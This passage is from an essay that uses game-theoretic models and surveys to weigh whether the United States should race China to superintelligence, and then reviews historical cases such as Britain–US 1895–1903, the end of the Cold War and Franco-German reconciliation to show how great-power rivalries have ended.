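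Wright and Amodei disagree mainly about *b*. Amodei calls AI-powered authoritarianism almost "too terrible to contemplate", which suggests a value near 0 or even negative, since some people would think a permanent tyranny worse than extinction. Wright thinks it isn't obvious that foreigners would fare worse under China, so for them *b* could be close to 1. Drexel agrees with Amodei that Chinese leadership would be bad, but he doubts that an American lead would by itself deliver a future worth 1. Lowering the value of an American-led future has a similar effect to raising *b*, because only the ratio between the two values matters. If an American-led future is worth 0.8, the break-even value of *b* falls to about 0.54.

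The dispute with Tegmark is over the risk of catastrophe. In this example, when racing carries a risk above about 41 percent, restraint is the better choice even if a future led by the rival is worth nothing. Tegmark can therefore reject the race without taking a position on China, and evidence about Chinese repression will not change his mind.

People also disagree about how racing affects who leads. Chhabra thinks American policy on chips can largely determine whether China catches up. Drexel expects China to stay close behind. Mateusz, writing in early 2025, found little sign that China's leaders were seeking world-dominating AI, and warned that an American crash programme might provoke them to start. If a Chinese response kept the more benign power's chance of leading below about 56 percent, racing would be the worse choice for every *b* from 0 to 1.

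The example also leaves out an option closer to what Amodei now advocates, which is to lead by slowing the rival. He called in September 2026 for slower development but still wants tight chip controls. Suppose such controls gave the more benign power a 70 percent chance of leading while the risk of catastrophe stayed at 5 percent. They would be worth 0.722 when *b* is 0.2 and 0.893 when it is 0.8, in both cases more than either racing or plain restraint. But this assumes that the rival does not respond by skipping safety tests or using force. With *b* at 0.8, a rise in the risk of catastrophe from 5 to just over 9 percent would cancel the gain over plain restraint.

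## Why a state may be unable to stop alone

The break-even example treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but each state's best choice depends on what the other will do. Premise 3 is usually stated as a claim from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices. The claim is that each state keeps racing because stopping alone would give the other the lead, even though both would be better off if both stopped. Whether this is right depends mostly on how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing the race.

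### A worked case

Two equally capable states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or to pause. Winning is worth 1 to a state and losing is worth 0. A catastrophe costs both of them *C*, so if *C* is 2, the drop from losing to catastrophe is twice as large as the drop from winning to losing. The other inputs are invented too:

- If both pause, there is no catastrophe and each has an even chance of leading in the end, so each gets 0.5.
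- If one races alone, the risk of catastrophe is 15 percent. If the world escapes, the racer wins 90 percent of the time.
- If both race, each adds its own 15 percent risk. The chance of escaping both is 0.85 × 0.85, so the total risk is 27.75 percent. If the world escapes, each wins half the time.

If the other state pauses, racing yields 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15*C*, which is more than the 0.5 from pausing only if *C* is below about 1.77. If the other state races, pausing yields 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15*C* and racing yields 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775*C*, so pausing is better only if *C* is above about 2.17.

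| What a state gets | *C* = 1 | *C* = 2 | *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races and the other pauses | 0.615 | 0.465 | 0.315 |
| It pauses and the other races | −0.065 | −0.215 | −0.365 |
| Both race | 0.084 | −0.194 | −0.471 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states therefore race and get 0.084 each, although each would get 0.5 if both paused. An unenforced promise to pause is worthless here, because each state would break it even if it were certain that the other would keep it.

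When *C* is 2, each state wants to match the other's choice to pause or race. Game theorists call this a trust game or stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, because neither state gains by changing course on its own. A state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 38 percent likely to pause. This threshold is sensitive to *C*, rising to 90 percent when *C* is 1.8.

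When *C* is 3, pausing is better whatever the other state does. A state that pauses alone is still much worse off than it would be under a joint pause, but joining the race would leave it even worse off.

Leaders' public statements seldom reveal which of these games they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and that Amodei agreed. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, since they also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. To tell the games apart, someone would have to ask the leaders whether they would race if they knew everyone else had stopped.

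The answer depends partly on premise 2, because the worse a government thinks its rival is, the less it has to lose from a catastrophe and the harder it finds it to stop. The previous section valued catastrophe at 0 and a future led by the less benign power at *b*. *C* therefore equals *b*/(1 − *b*), and the two boundaries fall where *b* is about 0.64 and 0.68. A government that puts *b* at 0.2 is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 0.8 should pause even if its rival does not.

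The trust game covers only a narrow range because a second racer nearly doubles the risk. If the second racer added no risk, a state would never do better by pausing while the other raced, and the game would be a trust game for every *C* above 1.77. The value of a joint pause matters even more. A value of 0.5 represents a slower contest that somebody still wins. If a joint pause instead preserved a balance of power that each state valued at 0.8, a state would never do better by racing while the other paused, because a lone racer gets at most 0.765.

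### How a race wears away caution

Developers also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus that team's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0, where the team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

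Each team weighs what a small cut in safety would add to its chance of winning against the extra chance of ruining its own victory. It settles where the two cancel. With a maximum capability of 1.5, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
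| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race much safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. The danger also rises when teams learn where they stand. A team that learns it is weak has to take more risks to have any chance of winning, and one that learns its lead is narrow cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

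The teams in the model choose once and cannot react to one another, which limits its apparent support for keeping progress secret. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can secretly build a large lead before its rival responds has more to gain from speeding up. In their other paper, firms that stop cannot restart. At middling levels of trust, making detection faster can at first do harm, because it tempts each firm to wait until it sees its rival stop. Only very fast detection makes it safe to stop first. With low trust, both firms race until disaster comes.

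Washington and Beijing can revise their policies every month, so models in which each side reacts to the other fit most of the contest better. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit a final sprint better if the sprint lasts only a few weeks and neither side can find out in time what the other is doing.

People have cut corners under this kind of pressure in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately. The researchers attribute unsafe choices to early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as appetite for risk. But each participant's unsafe choices added only to their own risk. A government worried about AI catastrophe would also have to fear the risks its rival takes,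 which might make it more careful or more fatalistic.

### When a joint pause could hold

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a simple test for telling the two games apart. In the model of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. Suppose acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 90 percent, and being first is worth 10 more than being second. Acceleration then gains it 4 on average. If the expected shared cost of a riskier AGI is below 4, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is above 4, they are in a trust game. (A second accelerating country adds no danger in this model, so it never pays to hold back alone.)

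When the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, the result depends on how soon they expect it. With a shared cost of 3, the net temptation is 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a country will keep to the normal pace as long as doing so earns it about 0.11 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 percent, the normal pace has to earn 1 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI approaches. It may be hard already, because faster development usually brings better products sooner. The threat that a rival will retaliate by accelerating permanently can help, but only if each country can see what the other is doing. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, also finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

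*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule of thumb for whether to build superintelligence when a rival pauses. It assigns a value of 0 to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence and assumes that a lone builder always succeeds. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, building is worse than pausing once the chance of doom passes 10 percent. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. A commenter objected that powerful people might value winning far more than this, since superintelligence could mean the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely.

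In that model, how bad it would be to lose does not affect which game the states are in, but it does affect how much trust they need. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 20 percent chance of happening, a state that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good should pause when it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will pause too. If it thinks losing is five times as bad, it has to be 71 percent sure. A government that greatly fears losing may therefore race even in a trust game.

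In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify an AI race also count against it. They argue that racing makes sense only if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. But such an advantage would also tempt the rival to attack first and make a coup at home easier. The new system would probably need a very sudden jump in capability to outclass every army and every other AI system, which would leave little time to adapt the methods for controlling it. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

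With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same, so verification would not have to be very good. But the payoffs illustrate a trust game and are not derived from the dangers. Another example from the same authors requires far more trust. In it, the United States has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. The United States should therefore build unless it is at least 90 percent sure that China won't. If war and tyranny raised the total danger of building to 30 percent, being 70 percent sure would be enough.

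All these calculations assume that a state's choice does not affect its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In a trust game, that effect could determine whether both states pause or race. When *C* is 2 in the worked case, two states that each put the other's chance of pausing at 50 percent would both pause. If one announces a crash programme and the other's estimate falls below 38 percent, both will race, and the state that made the announcement will see its rival's response as confirmation that it was right to race.

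### When the leading state could pause alone

The United States and China are not equal in AI, and a gap between them changes the game. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint partly written by people at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, include such a gap in their model. It has four main variables:

- The capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
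- The winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 if the loser does just as well to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
- Uncertainty, *σ*. The higher it is, the less a lead in capability determines who wins.

A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, and a state that pauses accepts none. Let *q* be the other state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, a state will also pause when *C* is at least (*W*/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *q* − 1. If its rival races, the state will still pause when *C* is at least (0.85*W*/0.15) × (e^(0.15/*σ*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

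With equal states, a winner who takes everything and a *σ* of 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both states race (Preemption, in the paper's terms). Between the thresholds they are in a trust game, and above 8.9 both pause (Safe Harmony). Doubling *σ* lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Reducing *W* to 0.7 while keeping *σ* at 0.1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose *W* is 1, *σ* is 0.1, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader will then pause once *C* passes about 1.4, even if the laggard races, while the laggard keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops and its rival does not, which contradicts the claim that stopping alone is never in a leader's interest.

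But a state that pauses in this model keeps developing AI, only more slowly. The frontrunner in the example still wins 62 percent of the time after it pauses, and its victory carries no risk. If a pausing state could never win, it would gain nothing by pausing against a racer at any value of *C*, because the rival would bring the same 15 percent risk whether or not the frontrunner raced. The result therefore supports using part of a lead for caution, but it is little evidence on whether to abandon the technology.

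Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms gives a similar result. When the danger is high enough, in one stable pattern the leading firm advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. It can wait because it stays ahead in the meantime. But the firms in the model care only about profit, and a government that feared conquest would be much less willing to let its rival catch up.

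### Three weak assumptions

The 15 percent risk comes from surveys about the effects of AI in general, but the model needs the extra risk that racing adds. Roussel and colleagues cite answers from more than 2,700 AI researchers, of whom between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They also cite an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent, and note that the median estimate for extinction alone is often about 5 percent. In the worked case, with a 5 percent risk from each racer, racing against a country that pauses is worthwhile until *C* reaches 7.1. With a 30 percent risk, it is worthwhile only until *C* reaches 0.43. Experts' risk estimates differ by more than the gap between 5 and 30 percent, so no calculation of this kind can settle which game the two countries are playing.

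The models also tend to treat a joint pause as safe, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, systems that are already too capable remain dangerous until safety research catches up. Other developers might also continue in secret. If a joint pause carried even a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the point at which racing against a pauser stops being worthwhile in the worked case would rise from 1.77 to 2.9.

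The race may also have more than two players. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Most of them could never afford a frontier system, and the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so two players is a fair simplification for now. If computing becomes cheaper, more rivals could compete, and a state would find it harder to be confident that all of them will hold back. A state that is 80 percent sure that each of two independent rivals will hold back is only 64 percent sure that both will. Companies and political parties also compete within each country, and a government may keep racing because it could not win an election if it stopped, or because it cannot control its own firms.

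Leaders' decisions depend more on what they believe about *C* than on its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. But Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that President Trump rescinded Biden's order as one of his first acts in office. They also quote his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who believes that is in a prisoner's dilemma, at least in his own mind, even if most of the public isn't.

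### Whether there is a prize

Racing is tempting only if winning brings a large and lasting benefit. In the strongest version of the argument, the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that this would require the winner's military capability to jump faster than others could copy it, and that the winner would also have to be able to stop a nuclear-armed rival from retaliating.

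Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, think a lasting lead is unlikely because AI development has no end point and knowledge of how to build AI spreads. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but rivals now knew the approach worked, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies can also train a model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese firms of doing this with its models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

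Some technological leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson explain that these technologies are hard to copy because they depend on factories and on skills that nobody has fully written down, whereas AI research spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. But frontier AI also needs enormous numbers of chips, which are made with those same hard-to-copy machines. China can therefore learn how an American model works and still be unable to run as many copies of it.

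A gap of months would matter far more if AI systems took over AI research. At the start of 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate covers only released models, so it leaves out any that companies on either side are keeping private. An average of seven months is well short of the one to three years that Aschenbrenner had in mind when he compared a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the earlier speed.

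Arbel and Tokson reply that returns to research usually diminish and that hardware and electricity will slow progress. They add that China has an advantage in electricity, but they exaggerate in saying that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the whole American grid has. It added roughly 430 gigawatts, about a third of the American total. Their argument about nuclear weapons is stronger. Many of China's nuclear systems are not on any network and would be hard to disable by cyberattack, so even a very capable AI system might not protect its owner from retaliation.

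They also argue that a state could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer or permanently disable its competitor, which they regard as an abomination. That is a good reason for Americans not to do it, but it won't reassure an American who fears that China would do it, or a Chinese official who has read Amodei's plan for military superiority.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that whether a country can win an AI race depends on how fast the technology improves. If AI resembles electricity, cars or computers, nobody wins in any lasting sense, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse technology and then catches up. There is a real winner if AI improves itself so fast that a country six months ahead gains centuries of technology overnight. But the makers of such a system would have no time to check it, so people who expect this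 kind of race should be especially worried about losing control. Alexander complained that people treat AI as an ordinary technology when they dismiss the danger, then abandon that view when they argue against slowing down.

This argument works well against anyone who holds both views. It is weaker against the intermediate case that worries Aschenbrenner and Amodei, in which AI speeds up research over a year or two. That could be slow enough for the leader to keep testing its systems but too fast for a rival with fewer chips to catch up. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely, because the losing side would see the result coming and could steal the technology or attack. If they are right, the leader is less certain of winning, and the race is also more dangerous.

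### Whether China is racing

People who argue for racing often assume that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes this in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*. He thinks that American companies are racing and that China's strategy puts long-term economic development first. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he warned that the story of a race for decisive advantage could become self-fulfilling. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by one of his co-authors in the newsletter Transformer, describes how technology executives promoted the story in advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. They had an obvious interest in promoting it because it helped them resist regulation, though this does not show that the story is false.

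Chinese policy considerably supports his view. The "AI Plus" plan that China's government issued in August 2025 aims to have AI devices and agents in use across more than 70 percent of the economy's relevant areas by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It sets no date for building AGI. Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may be focusing on spreading AI widely while the United States focuses on the most advanced models.

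Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, presented a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used his announcement to argue that a ban on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that AGI is his company's goal. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argued in January 2025 that the Chinese state is taking a different route to AGI by deploying AI throughout the city of Wuhan so that it learns from the physical world.

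Official language doesn't resolve the disagreement. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". A government's published plans are decent evidence of where most of its money goes, but a secret programme would not appear in them. China's shortage of advanced chips also makes its behaviour harder to interpret, because a government that did not yet have enough chips to race to superintelligence would emphasise practical uses whether or not it wanted to race.

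The evidence so far fits the view that China's government wants AI used throughout the economy, while its leading companies want to build AGI. Beijing could quickly adopt the companies' goal if it came to believe that Washington was about to gain a decisive advantage. This makes it risky for American planners to assume that China will stay out of the race to AGI, or to announce that they intend to win it.

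How much China's intentions matter depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the United States would race even if it knew that China had stopped, so fear of China would not be the real reason for racing. In a trust game, China's intentions are decisive, and evidence that it is not racing makes an American pause much safer. If Chinese companies advance largely through leaks and imitation of American work, an American pause would slow them down too, at least until they had copied everything available. If they can advance just as fast on their own, a seven-month American lead would allow a pause of about seven months before China caught up.

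## How great-power rivalries have ended

A seven-month pause would leave the rivalry itself in place. Rivalries between great powers do end, though, and a state can leave one by any of five exits:

- Defeat: it loses a war and with it the means to compete, as Germany and Japan did in 1945.
- Collapse: it breaks up, as Austria-Hungary did in 1918.
- Settlement: the rivals resolve what they were quarrelling about, as China and Russia did with their border in 2004.
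- Realignment: both come to fear a third state more than each other, as Britain and Russia did before 1914.
- Unilateral withdrawal: it stops competing while it could still go on, without a matching promise from its rival.

### How often rivalries end, and why

Political scientists define rivalry so differently that only 23 of the 355 pairs of states proposed as rivals meet all six main definitions. Oh (2013), in *Understanding Contemporary Interstate Rivalries*, studied those 23. Six of the pairs had two distinct periods of rivalry, which makes 29 rivalries, and 19 of them had ended by 2006. War preceded seven of the 11 endings up to 1955, but only two of the eight since 1972. Three of the earlier rivalries ended without any shift in power between the two sides, and all three later resumed. Oh dates the end of the rivalry between China and India to 1996, but their soldiers fought in the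 Himalayas in June 2020 and at least 24 died.

In *Security, bargaining, and the end of interstate rivalry* (1996), which covers 1816 to 1988, the political scientist D. Scott Bennett found that rivals were more likely to settle when they faced an outside military threat or when the issue between them mattered less. Neither the balance of power between them nor war made a clear difference. In *Democracy, regime change, and rivalry termination* (1996), he argued that a change of regime and the presence of democracies in the rivalry also make an ending more likely. In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), he tested the explanations together on 63 enduring rivalries. Domestic politics and the importance of the issue were the most likely causes of an ending, but the results for outside threats now depended on how he measured those threats.

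Domestic politics could affect whether a rivalry ends, because some groups gain from it while others lose. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018) argues that a leader who comes to depend on different supporters may have different reasons to continue the rivalry.

Bennett's 1998 study also found that rivalries become more likely to end as they get older. This counts against premise 1, because if each clash locked a rivalry in more tightly, older rivalries would be less likely to end. But part of the effect may come from the definition of an enduring rivalry, which requires at least 20 years and so excludes rivalries that ended sooner.

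*How Rivalries End* (Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly, 2013) examines 32 attempts to calm strategic rivalries in ten hot spots, including Egypt and Israel and the two Koreas. In the successful attempts, a shock first broke the habit of treating the other side as an enemy. Leaders then revised their view of how threatening it was, and each side reciprocated the other's conciliatory moves. Because the book includes attempts that failed, its evidence is better than a list of shocks that preceded peace. But most of the rivals it studies are regional powers, and the mechanism may work differently between two states that have no stronger state to rely on.

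In *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), Charles Kupchan, who teaches international affairs at Georgetown University, compared 20 episodes since the thirteenth century, 12 in which states made a lasting peace and eight in which they failed or fell out again. In his account, a state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them. If the other side responds in kind, the two exchange further concessions, their societies mix more, and people on both sides eventually stop thinking of each other as enemies. He argues that peace requires compatible social orders and some sense of a shared culture, but not democracy, and that trade helps only after politicians have made the first move.

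Those two conditions would be bad news for the United States and China, but Kupchan's critics doubt them. Taliaferro, Anderson and colleagues (2012) debated the book with him in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 4*. Seva Gunitsky, one of the reviewers, pointed out that the Concert of Europe, which Kupchan counts as a success from 1815 to 1848, met neither condition. Another reviewer, Stacie Goddard, complained that his theory has so many elements that it's hard to imagine a case it would not fit. The early part of the sequence is easier to check because it consists of decisions with known dates.

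### Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1903

In July 1895 the American secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration. The prime minister, Lord Salisbury, refused four months later. On 17 December President Cleveland told Congress that the United States should determine the border on its own and then defend it, and newspapers in both countries discussed war.

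Just over two weeks later the German emperor publicly congratulated the Boers on defeating a British-led raid in southern Africa, which reminded ministers in London how few friends Britain had. On 11 January 1896 the cabinet decided to seek a settlement, although Salisbury was inclined against it. The arbitrators gave Britain most of the disputed land in 1899, so its main concession was accepting that Washington could demand arbitration.

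Britain made more concessions. In 1901 it gave up its right under an 1850 treaty to share control of any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British judge on a tribunal over Alaska's border voted with the Americans against the two Canadians. Britain then brought home most of its warships and garrisons from the region.

In 1895 Britain had a much stronger navy than the United States, but the American economy was already larger and growing faster. Britain therefore conceded while it was ahead at sea but could not expect to stay ahead. Germany, France and Russia all worried Britain but hardly troubled the United States, so a threat to one side was enough to end the rivalry. Elected government alone does not explain the change, since both countries already had it during the war scare. Kupchan gives some of the credit to a feeling of Anglo-Saxon kinship. Goddard, in the same roundtable,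 thinks that talk of kinship mainly helped British leaders win support for a retreat they had chosen for strategic reasons, and the timing of the cabinet's decision favours her view.

Kupchan calls this the only peaceful change of hegemon on record. It is also the closest any of these cases comes to a leading state stepping aside. But Britain gave up only one region, to a country that had no ambition to take the British Isles, and used the ships this freed to keep competing with Germany.

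### The United States and China, 1969 to 1979

Chinese and Soviet soldiers fought over an island in the Ussuri River in March 1969. That August, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. Mao Zedong had meanwhile asked four marshals to assess the threats to China. They judged the Soviet Union more dangerous than the United States, and one of them, Chen Yi, suggested high-level talks with Washington.

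President Nixon wanted leverage over Moscow and help in getting out of Vietnam. He eased restrictions on trade with China and travel there in July 1969 and ended the US Navy's regular patrols of the Taiwan Strait in November. His national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972.

On paper the United States, the stronger side, gave up more. In 1972 it accepted the withdrawal of all its forces from Taiwan as its eventual aim. On 1 January 1979 it switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and it gave notice that it was ending its defence treaty with the island. China dropped its demand that Washington settle the Taiwan question before relations could improve. Relations improved even though China was a dictatorship and, in 1972, still in the middle of the Cultural Revolution. In *Decline or Renewal?*, the historian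 Philip Zelikow (2019) describes China's approach to Washington as a retreat by a country that this upheaval had weakened against the Soviet Union.

A common enemy, the Soviet Union, made this exit possible but also fragile. Owsiak and Rider argue in *Clearing the hurdle* that rivals who sign a border agreement have overcome their distrust of each other's promises. Britain and the United States had signed such an agreement by 1903, but Washington and Beijing had only postponed the question of Taiwan. Thompson and his colleagues date the second rivalry from a crisis over Taiwan after the Soviet Union was gone. Oh notes that another list of rivalries treats the first as never having ended.

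### The end of the Cold War, 1985 to 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. The economy was barely growing, and military spending was perhaps 15 percent of it or more. That August, he unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear tests. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about 18 months.

In May 1987 a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister and other senior officers, which made it easier to cut the forces they had commanded.

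Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations on 7 December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. In Europe as a whole it would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft. He did not make any of this conditional on Western cuts.

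These cuts impressed Western governments more than the test ban had, probably because Gorbachev could restart tests at any time but could not quickly rebuild a disbanded tank division. They also reduced the forces NATO most feared. Even so, President George H. W. Bush's new administration spent the first months of 1989 reviewing its policy. Better evidence of Soviet intentions came later that year, when communist governments fell from Poland to East Germany and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks.

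In the Cold War, the Soviet Union was the weaker side and conceded nearly everything, and no common enemy pushed it and the United States together. World Politics Review's *How Enemies Become Friends* reports Kupchan's view that the grand gesture has to come from the stronger side, or it will look desperate. Gorbachev's cuts fit this view only if strength is measured by tanks in Europe, where he was ahead, rather than by economies. Political reform at home made his promises more believable, but he announced the cuts before the first competitive Soviet elections, in March 1989.

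Moscow accepted a united Germany inside NATO in 1990, more than a year before the Soviet state broke up in December 1991. The Cold War therefore ended mostly through Soviet concessions, with the collapse coming afterward. Soviet weakness doesn't fully explain the timing, because another general secretary could have cut living standards and kept competing for years. Thompson and a co-author date the start of a new rivalry between the United States and Russia to 2007.

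### France and Germany after 1945

France and Germany went to war in 1870, 1914 and 1939. Germany's defeat in 1918 did not end their rivalry, so defeat alone cannot explain why it ended after 1945. The defeat in 1945 was more complete, with Allied troops occupying the whole country. France first tried to keep Germany weak. It sought to detach the industrial Ruhr and took control of the economy of the Saar, a coal region on the border. But by 1949 the United States was rebuilding West Germany as a barrier to the Soviet Union, and France could no longer hope to keep it weak.

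On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and West German coal and steel under a joint authority, so that neither country could prepare for war against the other. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, agreed the same day. Four more countries joined, and the treaty creating the authority took effect in July 1952. In October 1955 the Saar's voters rejected a plan that France had backed, and France then let the region join West Germany, which ended the last territorial quarrel between the two countries.

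As in 1896, the side that made the offer had an advantage it was about to lose. Both countries were democracies, but they had also been democracies in the 1920s. The Soviet threat and American support helped. Anderson and Gunitsky, two reviewers in Taliaferro and colleagues, argue that Kupchan's account underrates American aid and bases. With American troops stationed in Germany, France did not have to rely on German promises alone. The United States and China have no stronger state to reassure them in this way.

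### Pulling back

In each of these cases the two sides were dealing with each other. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) studies something closer to withdrawal, called retrenchment, in which a declining great power cuts its commitments to match its means. It covers 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economic output and stayed down for at least five years. The declining power retrenched in 11 to 15 of these cases, depending on how strictly one defines retrenchment.

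War broke out near the time of the fall in rank in only one to four of the 18 cases. The declining power later regained its old rank in six of the 15 cases where it retrenched, and in none of the other three. With only three cases to compare against, this is weak evidence that retrenchment helps recovery. If the six recoveries had been distributed at random among the 18 cases, there would still have been about a 27 percent chance that none fell among those three.

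Declining powers also kept competing. The summary *Resurrecting Retrenchment* reports that their military spending still rose by an average of 2.2 percent over five years, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers. They also signed more alliances.

Zelikow agrees that pulling back can work but objects to measuring decline by economic output alone. By that measure China never declined, despite the famine of 1958 to 1962 and the Cultural Revolution. During the famine years its government became more aggressive and attacked India, but it responded to the Cultural Revolution by approaching the United States. Russia's experience worries him more. It retreated in East Asia after losing to Japan in 1905, reconciled with Britain and recovered so well that by 1914 its ministers were more prepared for a confrontation, while German leaders feared its growing strength.

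Other critics think retrenchment is dangerous for the United States in particular. Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth called it a massive experiment, because American alliances discourage allies from arming against their neighbours. The Federalist's *The Case for Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment Post Trump* (2019) reports Joshua Shifrinson's finding that rising states prey less on a declining state that can still impose heavy costs on them, which suggests that retreat is safest for a state that keeps that ability. If the United States slowed its AI work, it would still have its nuclear weapons, which should deter an attack unless a rival's AI could disable them.

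### Ming China and Tokugawa Japan

Between 1405 and 1433 the Ming dynasty sent seven fleets under the admiral Zheng He into the Indian Ocean, the first with about 27,000 men. It then stopped the voyages. Officials objected to the cost, and the Mongols, who captured an emperor in 1449, were a nearer danger. The dynasty also banned private overseas trade until 1567, when it opened a port because smuggling had made the ban unworkable. China did not send warships on another operation off East Africa until 2008, when it sent them to fight pirates.

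Zheng He had no rival in the Indian Ocean, so China did not leave a rivalry when it ended his voyages in 1433. Ming ships later defeated the Portuguese off the southern coast in 1521 and 1522 and helped drive Japan out of Korea in the 1590s. The dynasty fell in 1644 to rebels and to invaders who came by land. Britain's attack in 1839, which popular accounts blame on China's turn away from the sea, came 406 years after the last voyage. Historians who still see a missed opportunity argue that China lost skills and knowledge whose value nobody could have foreseen in 1433.

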